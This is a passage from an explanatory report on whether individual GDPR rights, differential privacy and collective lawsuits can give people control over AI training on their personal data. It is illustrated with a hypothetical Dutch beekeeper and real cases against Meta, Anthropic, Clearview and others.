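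Even a willing recipient may not be able to use the update. Suppose a Dutch health website downloaded a model last year and fine-tuned it on its own articles. The corrected model does not include that fine-tuning, so the website has to repeat it, and so does any company that built on the website's version. Nobody can send them a list of the parameters that concern Ida, because no such list exists.

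An output filter is usually part of the chatbot, not the model, so a company that downloads the model gets it unfiltered. The CNIL therefore expects the provider to give companies that deploy the model the means to filter it themselves. Approximate unlearning changes the model's parameters, so downloaded copies include it, but compressing the parameters may reverse it.

Ida can send her request to any company in the chain, and she will probably pick the one whose chatbot she used. If that company corrects its copy of the model, the developer that supplied it still has the uncorrected original. If she writes to the developer, the health website can keep describing her as a honey producer, and the developer may not know the website exists.

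## Whether individual rights could control training even if everyone could use them

Most of the obstacles Ida Brandsma has met so far exist because using her rights takes too much time, work or money. Developers can't write to everyone, read 40,000 documents for every Jan de Vries or retrain a model for each deletion, and Ida has no time to chase hundreds of companies. Better software might one day remove these obstacles. Suppose it does, and Ida can press a button that makes every developer find whatever it holds about her, show it to her, correct or delete it as she asks, and retrain its models accordingly, all within a minute and free of charge.

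Critics of data protection law say that people cannot use their rights against so many organisations. They also say that the rights would miss much of the problem even if using them took no effort. The American law professor Daniel Solove makes both claims in *The Limitations of Privacy Rights*. He cites an estimate that reading all the relevant privacy notices would take a person more than 200 hours a year, but he also writes: "Even without the scaling problems, rights are doomed to fail."

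### Knowing when to press the button

Solove calls the approach behind these rights "privacy self-management". The law gives people choices about their data and expects them to weigh the costs and benefits. He thinks they can't, because the benefits are immediate (a useful app, something to watch) while the risks are vague and depend on what data companies later combine. A photograph may now carry the place and time it was taken, and software can identify the people in it, so someone who shared one years ago took a risk she had no way of assessing. When Ida offered her hives in 2017, she could hardly have considered that a chatbot might one day answer questions about her.

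This counts more against consent, which people give in advance, than against the button, which Ida can press whenever she learns something new. She would still have to guess what a developer might do with her post, but she might reasonably delete it without knowing. The law could decide for her only by overriding her choice. Solove (2013) concedes in *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma* that such paternalism denies people even more freedom than consent that means little.

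His better argument is that data about one person often reveals something about another. He illustrates it with the board game Clue (Cluedo in Europe), in which players find a murderer by eliminating suspects. A company keeps a record on each of the six characters and marks Colonel Mustard guilty and the others innocent. If Mustard has his record deleted, anyone who sees the other five records can still work out that he is guilty. To protect him, the company would also have to delete the finding that the others are innocent, and those five would have good reason to object.

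### What other beekeepers reveal about Ida

In most real cases, companies draw weaker conclusions from much more data. Suppose 10,000 beekeepers have written online about their hives and their health, and none of them minds a developer using their posts. A model trained on the posts learns that people who give away all their hives in midsummer have often just had a severe allergic reaction. Ida has pressed her button, so the model contains nothing about her. She then applies for insurance and truthfully mentions that she kept bees until July 2017, when she gave them all away. The insurer's software, built on the model, suggests she is allergic to stings.

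In *Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections*, Solon Barocas and Helen Nissenbaum call this mechanism the "tyranny of the minority", because a few people who agree to disclose something in effect decide for everyone who resembles them. Their example is the American retailer Target, which knew some customers were pregnant because they had joined its baby shower registry. Analysts looked for what was distinctive about these women's purchases, then searched for the same pattern in the records of customers who had told Target nothing about a pregnancy.

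Refusing to share data for training becomes less useful as the people who agree come closer to being a representative sample, and that sample can be small. In opinion polling, a random sample of 10,000 people estimates the share of a population with some trait to within about one percentage point, 19 times out of 20, whether the population is one million or 400 million. The estimate would be just as good if everyone outside the sample refused to take part.

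People who agree are not a random sample. The volunteers in noyb's survey were mostly men, so a model trained only on their data would probably be worse at guessing things about women. Refusal therefore gives some protection to a group if nearly all its members refuse. But a wrong guess can do as much harm as a correct one, and a developer may not need many volunteers.

Barocas and Nissenbaum would keep consent as one safeguard among several, as it is in medicine, where a patient signs the form only after an ethics board has judged the risks of a trial reasonable. They argue that in data protection, getting a signature or removing names has been enough to make almost any practice acceptable. That describes American law better than the GDPR, which requires a developer relying on legitimate interest to weigh people's interests before it starts. But the developer does the weighing itself, whereas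 a medical researcher has to leave that judgment to an ethics board.

### Adam's tattoo and Ben's detention

The legal scholar Salomé Viljoen (2021), in *A Relational Theory of Data Governance*, builds a general theory on this point. She imagines a company that sells police software for recognising gang tattoos. In one version, the company trains the software on photographs that the authorities took of prisoners, including a man called Adam. The police then use it to detain Ben, a stranger with the same tattoo. Adam would probably have refused if he had been able to, and his picture could not then have led the police to Ben.

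In the other version, Adam regrets his time in the gang. He posts a photo of his tattoo on a website for enthusiasts and labels it as a gang tattoo, hoping to help identify other members. The company buys the website and trains on its pictures, and the police detain Ben. Adam has nothing to complain about, since the company did what he wanted, but Ben has a serious complaint even though he never gave the company any data.

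Viljoen calls the relation between Adam and the company "vertical" and the relation between Adam and Ben "horizontal". Data protection law mostly deals with the vertical relation. But companies collect data largely to learn how people resemble one another, so she thinks the horizontal relation produces much of the value and much of the harm. Ben is affected in the same way whether the company learned what the tattoo means from Adam or from someone else, so stronger rights for Adam would help Ben only by chance. She concludes that democratic institutions should decide what data companies and governments collect and for which purposes, and that these institutions might sometimes make collection compulsory, for example to run a fair water supply.

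In the EU, people in Ben's position can do more than this suggests. A note that Ben is probably a gang member is information about him even if it is wrong, and so is the insurer's guess about Ida's allergy. If a private company makes the match, Ben can ask to see the note, dispute it and object to it, and the GDPR restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing. These rights begin when somebody applies the software to him, so they give him no say in whether anyone should build it.

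The data may also be the wrong thing to regulate. A law that stopped police from detaining people over a tattoo would protect Ben whatever pictures the company had used. Viljoen could accept such a law as a democratic decision about data relations, but it would not require any control over training.

### What happens to the price of Ida's data

Economists call this effect an externality, a cost that a transaction imposes on someone outside it. *Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) models a platform that offers to buy people's data. Everyone in the basic model knows what is going on and can refuse freely, as if they all had Ida's button.

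The model measures "leaked information" about a person, which is the amount by which data improves the platform's guess about them. If X is the characteristic the platform wants to know, x̂ is its best guess from the data it has bought, and σ² is the variance of X (its average squared error with no data), then

leaked information = σ² − E[(X − x̂)²]

where E stands for the average. Data about one person can leak information about another if their characteristics are correlated. In the simplest case, where each person's data reveals that person's characteristic exactly, buying Jan's data removes a share ρ² of the uncertainty about Ida, where ρ is the correlation between them.

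Acemoglu and colleagues illustrate this with two users, one of whom cares much more about privacy. Suppose these users are Jan and Ida, and the correlation between their data is 0.9. Knowing everything about either person is worth €100 to the platform. Jan would lose €50 if the platform knew everything about him, and Ida would lose €300.

| Who sells | Leaked about Jan | Leaked about Ida | Platform pays | Platform's profit | Gain or loss to all three together |
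|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0% | 0% | €0 | €0 | €0 |
| Only Jan | 100% | 81% | €50 | €131 | −€112 |
| Both | 100% | 100% | €66.50 | €133.50 | −€150 |

Ida values her privacy at €300. When Jan sells his data, the platform learns 81% of what there is to know about her, so she loses €243. Selling her own data would cost her only another €57, so she accepts that price. Once she has sold, refusing would save Jan only 19% of the €50 he places on his privacy, so the platform can pay him €9.50. Jan and Ida each choose sensibly given what the other does, but together with the platform they end up €150 worse off than if nobody had traded. If Jan and Ida were unconnected, Jan would sell for €50, Ida would refuse, and nobody would lose.

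The sale causes harm when someone who cares little about privacy shares data that reveals a lot about someone who cares a great deal. If both cared little, the sale would be efficient. Acemoglu and colleagues find that competition between platforms does not prevent this harm, and that shutting down the data market can leave people better off.

Scrapers pay nothing, so the prices don't apply to AI training, but the reasoning about refusal still does. Ida has less reason to object if an AI model can infer the same things about her without her data. This is another reason to be cautious about taking a low number of objections to Meta's training as approval. The economic model treats everything a platform learns about a person as a loss to that person, but Ida might be glad that a chatbot has learned from other people's allergies how to advise her on hers.

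*The Privacy Externality of Disclosing Correlated Data* (2026) studies how a company that passes on data it already holds changes the prices other companies charge customers who never dealt with the first company. Ida's insurer would fit that pattern. *The Economics of Social Data* (2020) concludes that control rights like those in the GDPR are not enough to make data use efficient, and suggests consumer unions that bargain with platforms.

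Acemoglu and colleagues propose that an intermediary transform each person's data to remove whatever it reveals about others. This might work for advertising profiles, but it would hardly work for a language model, because it would remove what many people's writing has in common, which is what the developer wants the model to learn.

### How little one withdrawal changes

Computer scientists have a precise way to say that one person's data barely affects a result. They call it differential privacy. Let M be a training procedure that involves some randomness, D a dataset that includes Ida's data, and D′ the same dataset without it. The procedure is differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets and every set S of possible results,

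Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

and the same holds with D and D′ exchanged. In words, adding or removing one person's data can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε. The number ε, epsilon, sets the strength of the guarantee. If it is 0.1, the factor is about 1.105.

Suppose a developer trains with a strong differential privacy guarantee, and training without Ida's data has a 10% chance of producing a model that would lead the insurer to turn her down. With her data, the chance must lie between about 9% and 11%, so withdrawing can change it by about one percentage point at most. *Differential Privacy* (Nissim, Steinke and colleagues, 2018) explains the guarantee as protecting a person's information "as if her information were not used in the analysis at all", which is also the most that Ida could achieve by withdrawing. A developer can't offer her both a strong guarantee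 and any real influence over what the model learns in general.

Differential privacy does not prevent harm from general findings. Cynthia Dwork (2011), one of its inventors, gives the example of Mary, a smoker whose insurance premiums rise after a study finds that smoking causes cancer. Her premiums would have risen whether or not she took part in the study, so the harm comes from the finding rather than her participation. The finding also persuades her to join a programme to stop smoking.

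The guarantee can also help a company keep what it learned from people whose records it has erased. The Future of Privacy Forum's *PETs Use Case* (2025) describes work by Oblivious and an unnamed insurance company on personal data that the law requires companies to erase. Using differential privacy, an insurer can delete the individual records and keep the overall trends. If Ida's insurer did this, she could have her hospital claim erased, and the insurer would still know how often beekeepers make such claims.

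Most commercial language models come with no such guarantee. Withdrawing one post from billions of documents will still usually have a tiny effect, but without the guarantee nothing limits how large the effect could be in exceptional cases.

### Facts about one person, and small groups

Memorisation is the main exception. Suppose a model trained without Ida's post would produce her exact e-mail address once in a million attempts with a certain prompt, and a model that had memorised the post would do so once in five. Her post has multiplied the probability by 200,000, which is possible only if ε is at least 12.2 (the natural logarithm of 200,000). Withdrawing it before training would by itself keep the probability at one in a million, because nobody else's data contains the address. Subramani and colleagues found a rate of about one in five for e-mail addresses in their largest model.

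The definition also depends on what it counts as one person's data, a choice covered by the *unit of privacy* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency. A developer that doesn't know who wrote what might count each document separately. Jan appears in 60 documents, so with an ε of 0.1 for each, his total could reach 6. Removing all 60 could then change the probability of an outcome by a factor of up to 403. The guarantee is strong for Ida but weak for Jan, and weaker still for a local politician.

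The same multiplication applies to groups. If k people withdraw together, the limit becomes e^(kε). With an ε of 0.1 for each person, the limits are as follows.

| People who withdraw together | Largest factor by which an outcome's probability can change |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 2.7 |
| 30 | 20 |
| 100 | 22,026 |

These are upper limits, so 100 people may withdraw their data and change nothing. Their effect depends on how much of the relevant data is theirs. If 100 of the roughly 450 million people in the EU withdraw, a model will write English as well as before. But suppose 100 patients with a rare disease have written nearly everything online about living with it. A model can still learn what the disease is like if one of them withdraws, but the developer loses nearly all of that material if they all do. Ida's button doesn't let them withdraw as a group, since each person can withdraw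 only their own data and has little reason to do so unless the others will too.

### The defence of individual rights

Margot Kaminski answers the critics in *The Case for Data Privacy Rights (Or 'Please, a Little Optimism')*. She accepts that individual rights are not sufficient but argues that data privacy law needs them. They express the dignity and autonomy that people have historically wanted privacy to protect, and they are part of how the law governs companies. In the United States, they may also help privacy laws survive free speech challenges under the First Amendment.

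Past cases support the governance argument. René Mahieu and Jef Ausloos, two data protection researchers, have argued that the right of access has a collective use, because journalists, workers and campaigners send requests to discover how an organisation treats everyone. In 2011 Max Schrems, then a law student, asked Facebook for his data and received a file of about 1,200 pages, including messages he had deleted. A later complaint by Schrems led the Court of Justice of the EU in 2015 to strike down Safe Harbour, an arrangement under which thousands of companies sent Europeans' data to the United States. The right to have search engines remove certain results about oneself began with one Spanish man's complaint that Google still linked his name to an old newspaper notice about his debts.

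Solove contrasts privacy rights with constitutional ones, since a free speech challenge can get a law struck down for everybody, while deleting a record usually affects only that record. The Schrems and Google cases show that privacy rights can also have wider effects, because a refused request can lead to a complaint and then to a ruling that binds other companies. Solove acknowledges that regulators learn of many violations through individual complaints, since outsiders can rarely detect violations otherwise. He adds that a company has to understand what data it holds to answer requests.

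Individual rights have produced fewer results against AI developers. The access request made through the Dutch authority revealed that OpenAI has no index of the people in its training data, but the regulator recorded no change to existing models, and noyb's two complaints are still pending. So far the rights have been more useful for getting information from developers than for making them change anything.

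The dignity argument does not depend on whether using the rights changes the model. Ida wrote her post for a few fellow beekeepers, and she may simply not want a company to make money from her account of the week she spent in hospital. Similarly, a patient can refuse to let medical students watch an examination, and the refusal has a point even if the students would learn just as much from the next patient.

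Viljoen agrees that some interests belong to individuals, such as not being singled out from aggregate data and controlling one's own biometric identifiers. But she points out that dignity also extends to facts a company infers. If an employer learns that a woman, Amy, is in early pregnancy, it hardly matters to her whether the employer found out from her fertility app or from software that inferred it with 95% confidence from what she had in common with other pregnant women. Amy could protect herself fully only if those women stopped sharing their data, but many of them want to use the app. Dignity gives Amy a strong claim over her own data and over guesses about her, but not over what other women choose to say about themselves.

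Ari Waldman makes a more political objection in *Privacy's Rights Trap*. He argues that individual rights lead people to see privacy as their own responsibility and displace reforms that would bind companies directly. That risk is real where legislators can pass a list of rights and declare the problem solved, and Waldman is writing about the United States. His view has weaker support in the EU, where the GDPR has always combined rights with duties that apply whether or not anyone complains. In its draft guidelines on scraping, the EDPB asks developers to filter out sensitive data without waiting for a request.

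### Which harms the rights fit

With the button, cost drops out, and what remains is whether Ida's own data, or information about her, causes the harm.

| Harm | Would removing Ida's data from training help? | Individual right that could help |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot repeats her e-mail address from her post | Yes, unless the address appears elsewhere | Erasure |
| A company profits from a post she wanted to take back | Yes, because the use is itself the harm | Objection |
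| A chatbot falsely calls her a commercial honey producer | Often not, and it may leave the model with less to go on | Rectification of the answer |
| An insurer guesses from other people's data that she has an allergy | No | Access to the guess, and objection to its use |
| An insurer charges all beekeepers more | No | None that would change the rate |

In the last case, the insurer has made no mistake that Ida could correct. She did keep bees, and beekeepers may well get stung more than other people. If every beekeeper in the Netherlands withdrew their data, the insurer could still use German posts or its own claims statistics. Parliament could forbid insurers to consider hobbies, and beekeepers could lobby for such a law, but they can't get one by sending requests to the insurer.

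## Class actions and representative actions

Neither Ida Brandsma nor Jan de Vries would find it worthwhile to hire a lawyer over a forum post. A lawsuit on behalf of thousands of people spreads the cost, and a court can order a company to change a practice for everyone, including people who never heard of the case. American and European law organise such lawsuits differently.

### Who may sue for whom

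In an American class action, one or a few members of a group sue on behalf of the whole group. Under Rule 23 of the federal court rules, a judge first decides whether to certify the class. The group must be too large for everyone to join the case by name, its members must share a legal or factual question, and the people who sue must have claims typical of the group and no conflict of interest with the rest. To claim money, they must also show that the shared questions outweigh those that differ from person to person. The outcome then binds every member who doesn't opt out.

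Personal data cases can pass this test. Law360's *Meta Users Win Class Cert. In Pixel Healthcare Data Suit* reports that a California judge certified four classes of Facebook users who allege that Meta collected their health information through tracking tools on healthcare providers' websites.

Rule 23 also requires individual notice to every member the lawyers can identify with reasonable effort. Like Article 14 of the GDPR, it doesn't require individual notice to people who can't be found. Those people still belong to the class, and the outcome binds them.

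Arnold & Porter's *Privacy Rights Group NOYB Now Qualified To Bring Collective Redress Actions* (2024) contrasts class actions with the EU system, in which only approved non-profit bodies can bring collective redress claims. The privacy group noyb became one of these bodies in December 2024.

Article 80 of the GDPR gives non-profit organisations active in data protection two legal routes. Under Article 80(1), a person can instruct such an organisation to complain or sue on their behalf and, if national law allows, to claim compensation. Under Article 80(2), a country may let these organisations complain and sue without anyone's instructions, but this does not cover compensation.

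The other route is the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2020/1828*, which covers breaches of the GDPR among many other laws. Every member state must let "qualified entities" ask a court to stop an unlawful practice or to order redress such as compensation. An entity seeking to stop a practice doesn't have to prove that anyone lost anything. For compensation, each country decides whether a claim covers only people who opt in or everyone who doesn't opt out, but people who live in another country are covered only if they opt in.

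Baker McKenzie (2025) counted few claims under the directive by November 2025. *From collective harm to redress* (2026), a newsletter from BEUC, the federation of European consumer organisations, reports that Spain has still not implemented it. The Spanish parliament has postponed its deadline for amendments 53 times.

In a 2022 case between Meta and the German federation of consumer organisations, the Court of Justice of the EU held that an organisation suing under Article 80(2) does not have to name the people whose data a company misused. It can describe a category of identifiable people, such as the members of a beekeeping forum. So a court could order a developer to stop using the forum without anyone knowing who Ida is, although a claim for money is harder.

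### A Dutch claim, stage by stage

The Netherlands has allowed collective claims for damages since 2020 under a law called the WAMCA. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) describes the procedure in an article on whether copyright holders could use it against AI developers. If a foundation used the procedure to sue a developer that had trained on Ida's forum, the foundation would need to know at almost every stage who the forum's members were.

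| Stage | What the court decides | What a claim over training data would need |
|---|---|---|
| Standing | Whether the foundation has sound governance, expertise, money and enough support | Supporters whose data the developer used |
| Similarity | Whether one procedure can settle the claims without examining each person's circumstances | A way to show whose data it used |
| Connection | Whether the case has a close link to the Netherlands | An idea of how many of these people live there |
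| Opting out | Who represents the group, and how long members have to leave (at least a month) | A way to tell them about the case |
| Merits | Whether the developer broke the law | Evidence that mostly sits with the developer |
| Payment | Who receives how much | Proof that each claimant belongs to the group |

In July 2026, the Dutch Supreme Court made the first stage of a class action harder to pass. A foundation called The Privacy Collective is suing Oracle and Salesforce for €10 billion on behalf of ten million Dutch internet users. An appeal court had accepted "likes" on the foundation's website as a sign of support. According to Houthoff's *Supreme Court rules on jurisdiction, representativeness and similarity* (2026), the Supreme Court found this threshold too low because the judgment will bind everyone who doesn't opt out. The foundation needs support from a sufficiently large part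 of the group, though supporters need not be members or have registered. The appeal court should also have checked whether the likes were anonymous and whether they came from people the foundation represents.

Ida could click "like" on a campaign against an AI developer, but she could not show that the developer had her post. The foundation could avoid this problem by defining the group more broadly, for instance as everyone who posted on certain forums before a certain date. The court would then have to accept that some members' posts may not be in the training data, which makes the claims less alike.

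BEUC cites an official evaluation which found that Dutch courts of first instance took 554 days on average to decide whether a collective action could go ahead. Appeals can lengthen this stage, as they did in the case against TikTok. According to the law firm CMS, the Dutch foundation SOMI sued TikTok in 2021, and the courts have not yet begun to consider whether TikTok broke the law. A case against Facebook got further. The Irish Times' *Dutch court finds Facebook Ireland misused data in class-action suit* (2023) reports that an Amsterdam court found Facebook had improperly used Dutch people's data for advertising between 2010 and 2020, but that the case had not reached the point where anyone could claim damages.

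The Dutch model also depends on a pending question. In August 2025 a Rotterdam court hearing a claim against Amazon asked the Court of Justice whether Article 80 allows a foundation to claim damages for people who never instructed it (*Case C-523/25, Stichting Data Bescherming Nederland*, Official Journal of the EU, 2025). If it does not, a foundation could claim damages only for people who had heard of the case and signed up, who would probably be a small share of those affected by AI training.

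### The attempts to stop Meta's training

A court that acts before training starts can avoid most of these problems, because it doesn't have to award compensation or order anything removed from a model. On 12 May 2025, about two weeks before Meta planned to start training on public posts, the consumer organisation of the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia asked the Cologne Higher Regional Court for an interim injunction against the company, a provisional order made after a quick review. It argued that Meta had not shown that the training was necessary, that Meta's protective measures would achieve little in practice, and that the plan would breach the ban on processing sensitive data and the Digital Markets Act.

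The judges rejected the application on 23 May. According to Digital Policy Alert, they found that Meta had a legitimate purpose and needed large volumes of data, and that its interests outweighed those of users given its safeguards. They saw no breach of the Digital Markets Act because, in their view, Meta was not matching individual users' data across the two services.

The judges' reasoning on sensitive data matters most for people like Ida. heise's *Cologne ruling* explains that they thought users who put such facts in a public post had made them public themselves. If the fact concerns somebody else, as when the beekeeping club posts about Ida's time in hospital, they assumed, without being entirely sure, that the ban applies only after she asks for the fact to be removed from the post or the training data. If they were right, an organisation suing for Ida could not rely on the ban until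 she had found the post and made a request, which is the work a collective action is supposed to save her.

Lawyers disagree about the ruling. Freshfields (2025), a law firm, finds it convincing and in line with the European regulators. Pesch (2025), in *AI hot mess*, criticises the court's use of evidence. She writes that the court relied on informal statements by a Meta manager but described them as formal affirmations, which would carry criminal penalties if false. The court also gave weight to a one-page press release that Ireland's regulator issued the night before the hearing and that cited no article of the GDPR. Pesch bases her account of the hearing on the minutes and two people who attended, one from the consumer organisation's side.

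The hearing also showed that regulators disagreed. The Hamburg authority told the court it had serious concerns and would start an urgent procedure to stop Meta in Germany. After the ruling, it dropped the plan for the sake of a consistent European position.

In noyb's *Meta AI* (2025), Max Schrems points out that an interim injunction requires much more proof than an ordinary case, so the consumer organisation could still win a full trial. But Meta began training on 27 May, and a later victory would not remove the posts from its models.

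SOMI brought the next case in another German state, asking the Schleswig-Holstein Higher Regional Court (2025) for an injunction on 27 June, a month after training had begun and 74 days after Meta had announced it. On 12 August the court dismissed the application as too late. German courts generally give claimants about a month to apply after they learn of a planned breach, and SOMI had received Meta's notifications in April.

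SOMI said the extent of the plan had become clear only at the Cologne hearing, and that it still did not know how far Meta was using people's data. The judges replied that the announcement had been specific enough, and that if SOMI really did not know what Meta was doing, its application might fail for that reason instead. An organisation must therefore sue within weeks, largely on the basis of what the company chooses to announce.

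Yet the judges agreed with SOMI that Meta's use of sensitive data about people without accounts was in all probability a breach. Meta had admitted that its model might reveal personal data about private individuals, though it called the probability extremely low, and the judges concluded that the model and the training data must then contain such data. They added that the people concerned, unlike those who appear in a search engine, cannot find out whether Meta has used their data. These conclusions did not help those people, because the court had already dismissed the case for lack of urgency.

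The largest threatened claim is noyb's against Meta, which noyb valued at €137 billion, or €500 for each of 274 million users. When noyb sent Meta a cease-and-desist letter in May 2025, Schrems spoke of more than 400 million European users, Foo reported for Reuters in *Advocacy group threatens Meta with injunction over use of EU data*. At €500 each, that count would bring the total to more than €200 billion.

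noyb's list of collective actions still marks the Meta case as "Planned", with no court or filing date, and the case seeks an injunction rather than damages. noyb filed its first collective action in Vienna in June 2026 against CRIF, a credit agency that scores most people in Austria. *Annual Report 2025 out now!*, which noyb published in October 2026, calls collective redress noyb's "primary new approach to enforcement". CRIF is an easier target than Meta in one respect, because a credit agency has a record on each person it scores.

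### What loss of control is worth

To award noyb's figure of €500 per person, a court would have to accept that training on someone's public posts causes damage, and that the damage is similar enough for everyone to receive the same sum.

The UK Supreme Court blocked a representative action for data protection damages in *Lloyd v Google* (2021). Google had secretly tracked iPhone users in 2011 and 2012 by getting round a privacy setting in Safari. Richard Lloyd, a former head of the consumer group Which?, sued on behalf of about four million of them and suggested £750 each, or some £3 billion in total. The court held that, under the data protection law of the time, people could claim for financial loss or distress but not for the breach alone. It also said that assessing damages would require knowing how much Google had tracked each person. Lloyd had tried to avoid this by claiming only for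 the minimum that everyone in the group had suffered, but the court thought that minimum was worth nothing.

The judges suggested that a representative could first ask for a ruling that Google had broken the law, after which each user could sue for damages. Hardly anyone would fund the first case, because it brings in no money, and hardly any users would sue for a few hundred pounds.

English courts have since become more generous to people who sue by name. Clifford Chance (2026) discusses a case in which more than 400 current and former police officers sued on one claim form after a pension administrator posted benefit statements to out-of-date addresses. In 2025 the Court of Appeal held that data protection claims need not meet a threshold of seriousness, although a claimant's fear of misuse must be well founded. The ruling does not help a representative who cannot name the four million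 people he acts for.

Competition law offers another route for collective claims. Law360's *Meta Fails To Cut Novel Damages From Facebook Data Claim* reports that Meta lost an appeal to stop millions of Facebook users from seeking "user damages" for the use of their data. These damages are roughly the fee users might have charged for permission, so they don't have to prove distress. But such a claim requires a company to have abused a dominant position, and many AI developers are not dominant.

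The Court of Justice of the EU requires people to prove damage to get compensation for a breach of the GDPR, but the damage need not be serious. It set out this rule in 2023, in a case about the Austrian postal service, which had used an algorithm to guess people's political sympathies. In October 2024 it accepted that even a short loss of control over one's data can count as damage.

In November 2024 the German Federal Court of Justice applied this to Facebook. Strangers had used the site's contact search to match phone numbers with profiles, and in 2021 somebody published the data of 533 million users. The court held that loss of control is damage in itself, even if nobody misuses the data and the person feels no particular anxiety, and suggested that about €100 might be appropriate compensation. Other German courts have gone higher. In a ruling published by Gesetze Bayern (2025), an appeal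 court considered €250 suitable for loss of control through third-party tracking tools, and OLG München (2025), the Munich appeal court, awarded one claimant €750 for unlawful processing.

At €100 each, Meta's 274 million EU users would have claims totalling €27.4 billion. But the Facebook users in the German case had lost control of phone numbers they had never published, whereas Meta trains on posts that anyone could already read. Meta would argue that people gave up control when they posted. A claimant could answer that she had let other users read her posts, but had not let a company build a product from them. The German ruling does not settle this dispute.

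Dutch courts may be the most open to a single claim on behalf of everyone affected. *TikTok ruling expands path for privacy collective claims in the Netherlands* (Tar, 2025) reports that the Amsterdam Court of Appeal has allowed users to claim collectively for distress and loss of control.

Claimants may soon also be able to argue that they paid with their personal data. The German consumer federation is still challenging a sentence on Facebook's 2015 registration page, which promised that the site "is and remains free". In *A social network is not free when you pay with your data* (2026), published in November, an adviser to the Court of Justice of the EU recommended treating personal data as a form of payment when a company uses it commercially. The court has yet to rule, and its ruling will concern advertising claims rather than compensation.

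American federal courts are stricter in that they award damages only to class members who suffered concrete harm. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit bureau had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible terrorists or criminals. The Supreme Court let only the 1,853 whose reports had gone to other companies claim damages, because the rest had not suffered such harm. Most people whose data is in a training set would struggle to show that a model had revealed anything about them to anyone.

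### A list of books and a database of faces

The largest settlement so far over the data behind AI models concerns copyright. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million books from pirate libraries. In June 2025 a federal judge in California, William Alsup, held that training on books was fair use but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic then settled with the authors and publishers for $1.5 billion, which received final approval in July 2026, as The Rio Times reports in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026).

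The class was workable because its lawyers could identify exactly which books it covered. The pirate libraries had catalogues, and Anthropic still had the files. The court limited the class to books with a standard identifying number whose owners had registered them with the US Copyright Office by certain dates, so the lawyers could look up whom to contact. Registration also entitled the owners to statutory damages, a sum fixed by law that they can claim without proving a loss.

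The final list had about 482,000 titles, so the payment was roughly $3,100 per title before legal fees. Statutory damages run from $750 to $150,000 per work, so at trial Anthropic risked between $362 million and $72 billion. That range explains why Anthropic was willing to pay so much even though it had just won on the question of training.

The list covered only about 7% of the copies Anthropic had downloaded. Some of the others were duplicates, but many authors received nothing because nobody had registered their books in the United States. A Dutch beekeeper's self-published manual would probably have been excluded for this reason. Even this class was workable partly because it left out the people who were hardest to identify. The money also covers only past copying, so authors who want to be paid for future training need a licence.

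Ida has none of these advantages. No official register records who wrote which forum post, the developer cannot list the people in its corpus, and the GDPR sets no fixed sum. A law in the United States might supply such a sum, but early claims there went badly for other reasons. In May 2024 a federal judge in San Francisco dismissed a class action over personal data in OpenAI's training, saying the complaint was so long and rhetorical that its legal claims were almost impossible to assess.

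In the case against Clearview AI, the law fixed the damages for each violation, but there was no list of the people affected. Clearview scraped billions of photographs from the web and sells police forces a tool that searches them by face. Illinois's biometric privacy law lets people claim $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless one. Damages for everyone in the database would have been far more than Clearview could pay.

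In March 2025 a federal judge in Chicago approved a settlement that gives the class a 23% stake in Clearview AI. The parties valued the stake at about $52 million, or about 52 cents per person if 100 million Americans are in the database. Members get money if Clearview goes public or is sold, or if a court-appointed official sells the stake or takes a share of revenue instead. They also benefit when Clearview sells more face searches. More than 20 state attorneys general objected, partly because the settlement did not stop Clearview from collecting faces.

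Clearview's product is a face search, so it can at least find a person. Ida would only have to send it another photograph of herself.

### Deleting the model

Paying compensation does not change a trained model. The Anthropic settlement required the company to destroy its pirated files but not any model. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, has required companies to delete models as well. In 2021 it settled with Everalbum, a photo storage company that had kept the photos of users who closed their accounts and had used customers' photos to develop face recognition. Everalbum had to delete the photos and any models or algorithms it had built with them. The FTC obtained similar orders against the company behind a weight-loss app for children in 2022 and against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid in 2023.

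A deletion order avoids the identification problem, because the company can delete the whole model without finding anyone in it. It would protect the 28 of Jan de Vries's documents that the developer can't find as well as the 32 that it can. It also works after training has finished, when an objection or an interim injunction comes too late. European regulators have the same power under the GDPR. In Opinion 28/2024 the EDPB says they may order a developer to erase a dataset or the model itself.

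The FTC's cases involved fairly small companies whose training data came largely from their own customers. The developer of a language model, by contrast, may have used five billion lawful documents along with some that it should have left out. Regulators have to act proportionately, and few would order the deletion of a model that millions of people use because it had trained on Ida's post. Deletion becomes more realistic when the breach affects the whole dataset, for instance if a court held that Meta had needed consent for every post. Even then, Meta could not recall the copies of its Llama models that people have already downloaded.

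The Cologne and Schleswig applicants asked the courts to forbid the processing, not to delete a model. An organisation that won a full trial could probably ask for deletion as a way of ending the breach, but no European court has yet ordered the deletion of a large language model.

### Who decides for the members

noyb has 5,400 supporting members, about one for every 50,000 Meta users in the EU. That doesn't make it a bad representative, since a small group can have the expertise that Ida lacks. But users did not choose it, and the 7% in its survey who wanted Meta to train on their data disagree with it. In a damages claim they could leave. An injunction has no opt-out, so if noyb won, Meta would have to stop using their posts too, unless it asked them for consent.

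Whoever pays for the case can also influence it. A claim for ten million people has high upfront costs, which outside investors often cover in return for a share of the proceeds. In May 2026 the Amsterdam District Court considered SOMI's claim against X, the social network. The court accepted how SOMI was organised because the Netherlands had already approved it as a qualified entity. But the funding agreement also covered SOMI's other lawsuits across the EU, and Houthoff reports that the judges asked how much money was available and how much control SOMI kept over its own case. An investor with a stake in several lawsuits might prefer to settle one cheaply to pay for another.

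American judges must find a class settlement fair before approving it, and Dutch settlements also need a judge's approval. Members who dislike the terms can object or leave, but they can't change them. Leaving is more useful when the claim is large. An author who disliked the Anthropic settlement could leave and sue alone for up to $150,000 a book. Ida could leave a settlement of her €100 claim, but a lawyer would charge her more than €100 to bring it again.

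## Data trusts, cooperatives and collective licences

A class action begins after a company has done something wrong and ends when the court closes the case. Ida Brandsma might do better with a permanent representative who negotiates with developers before they train on her posts.

### The 2019 proposal

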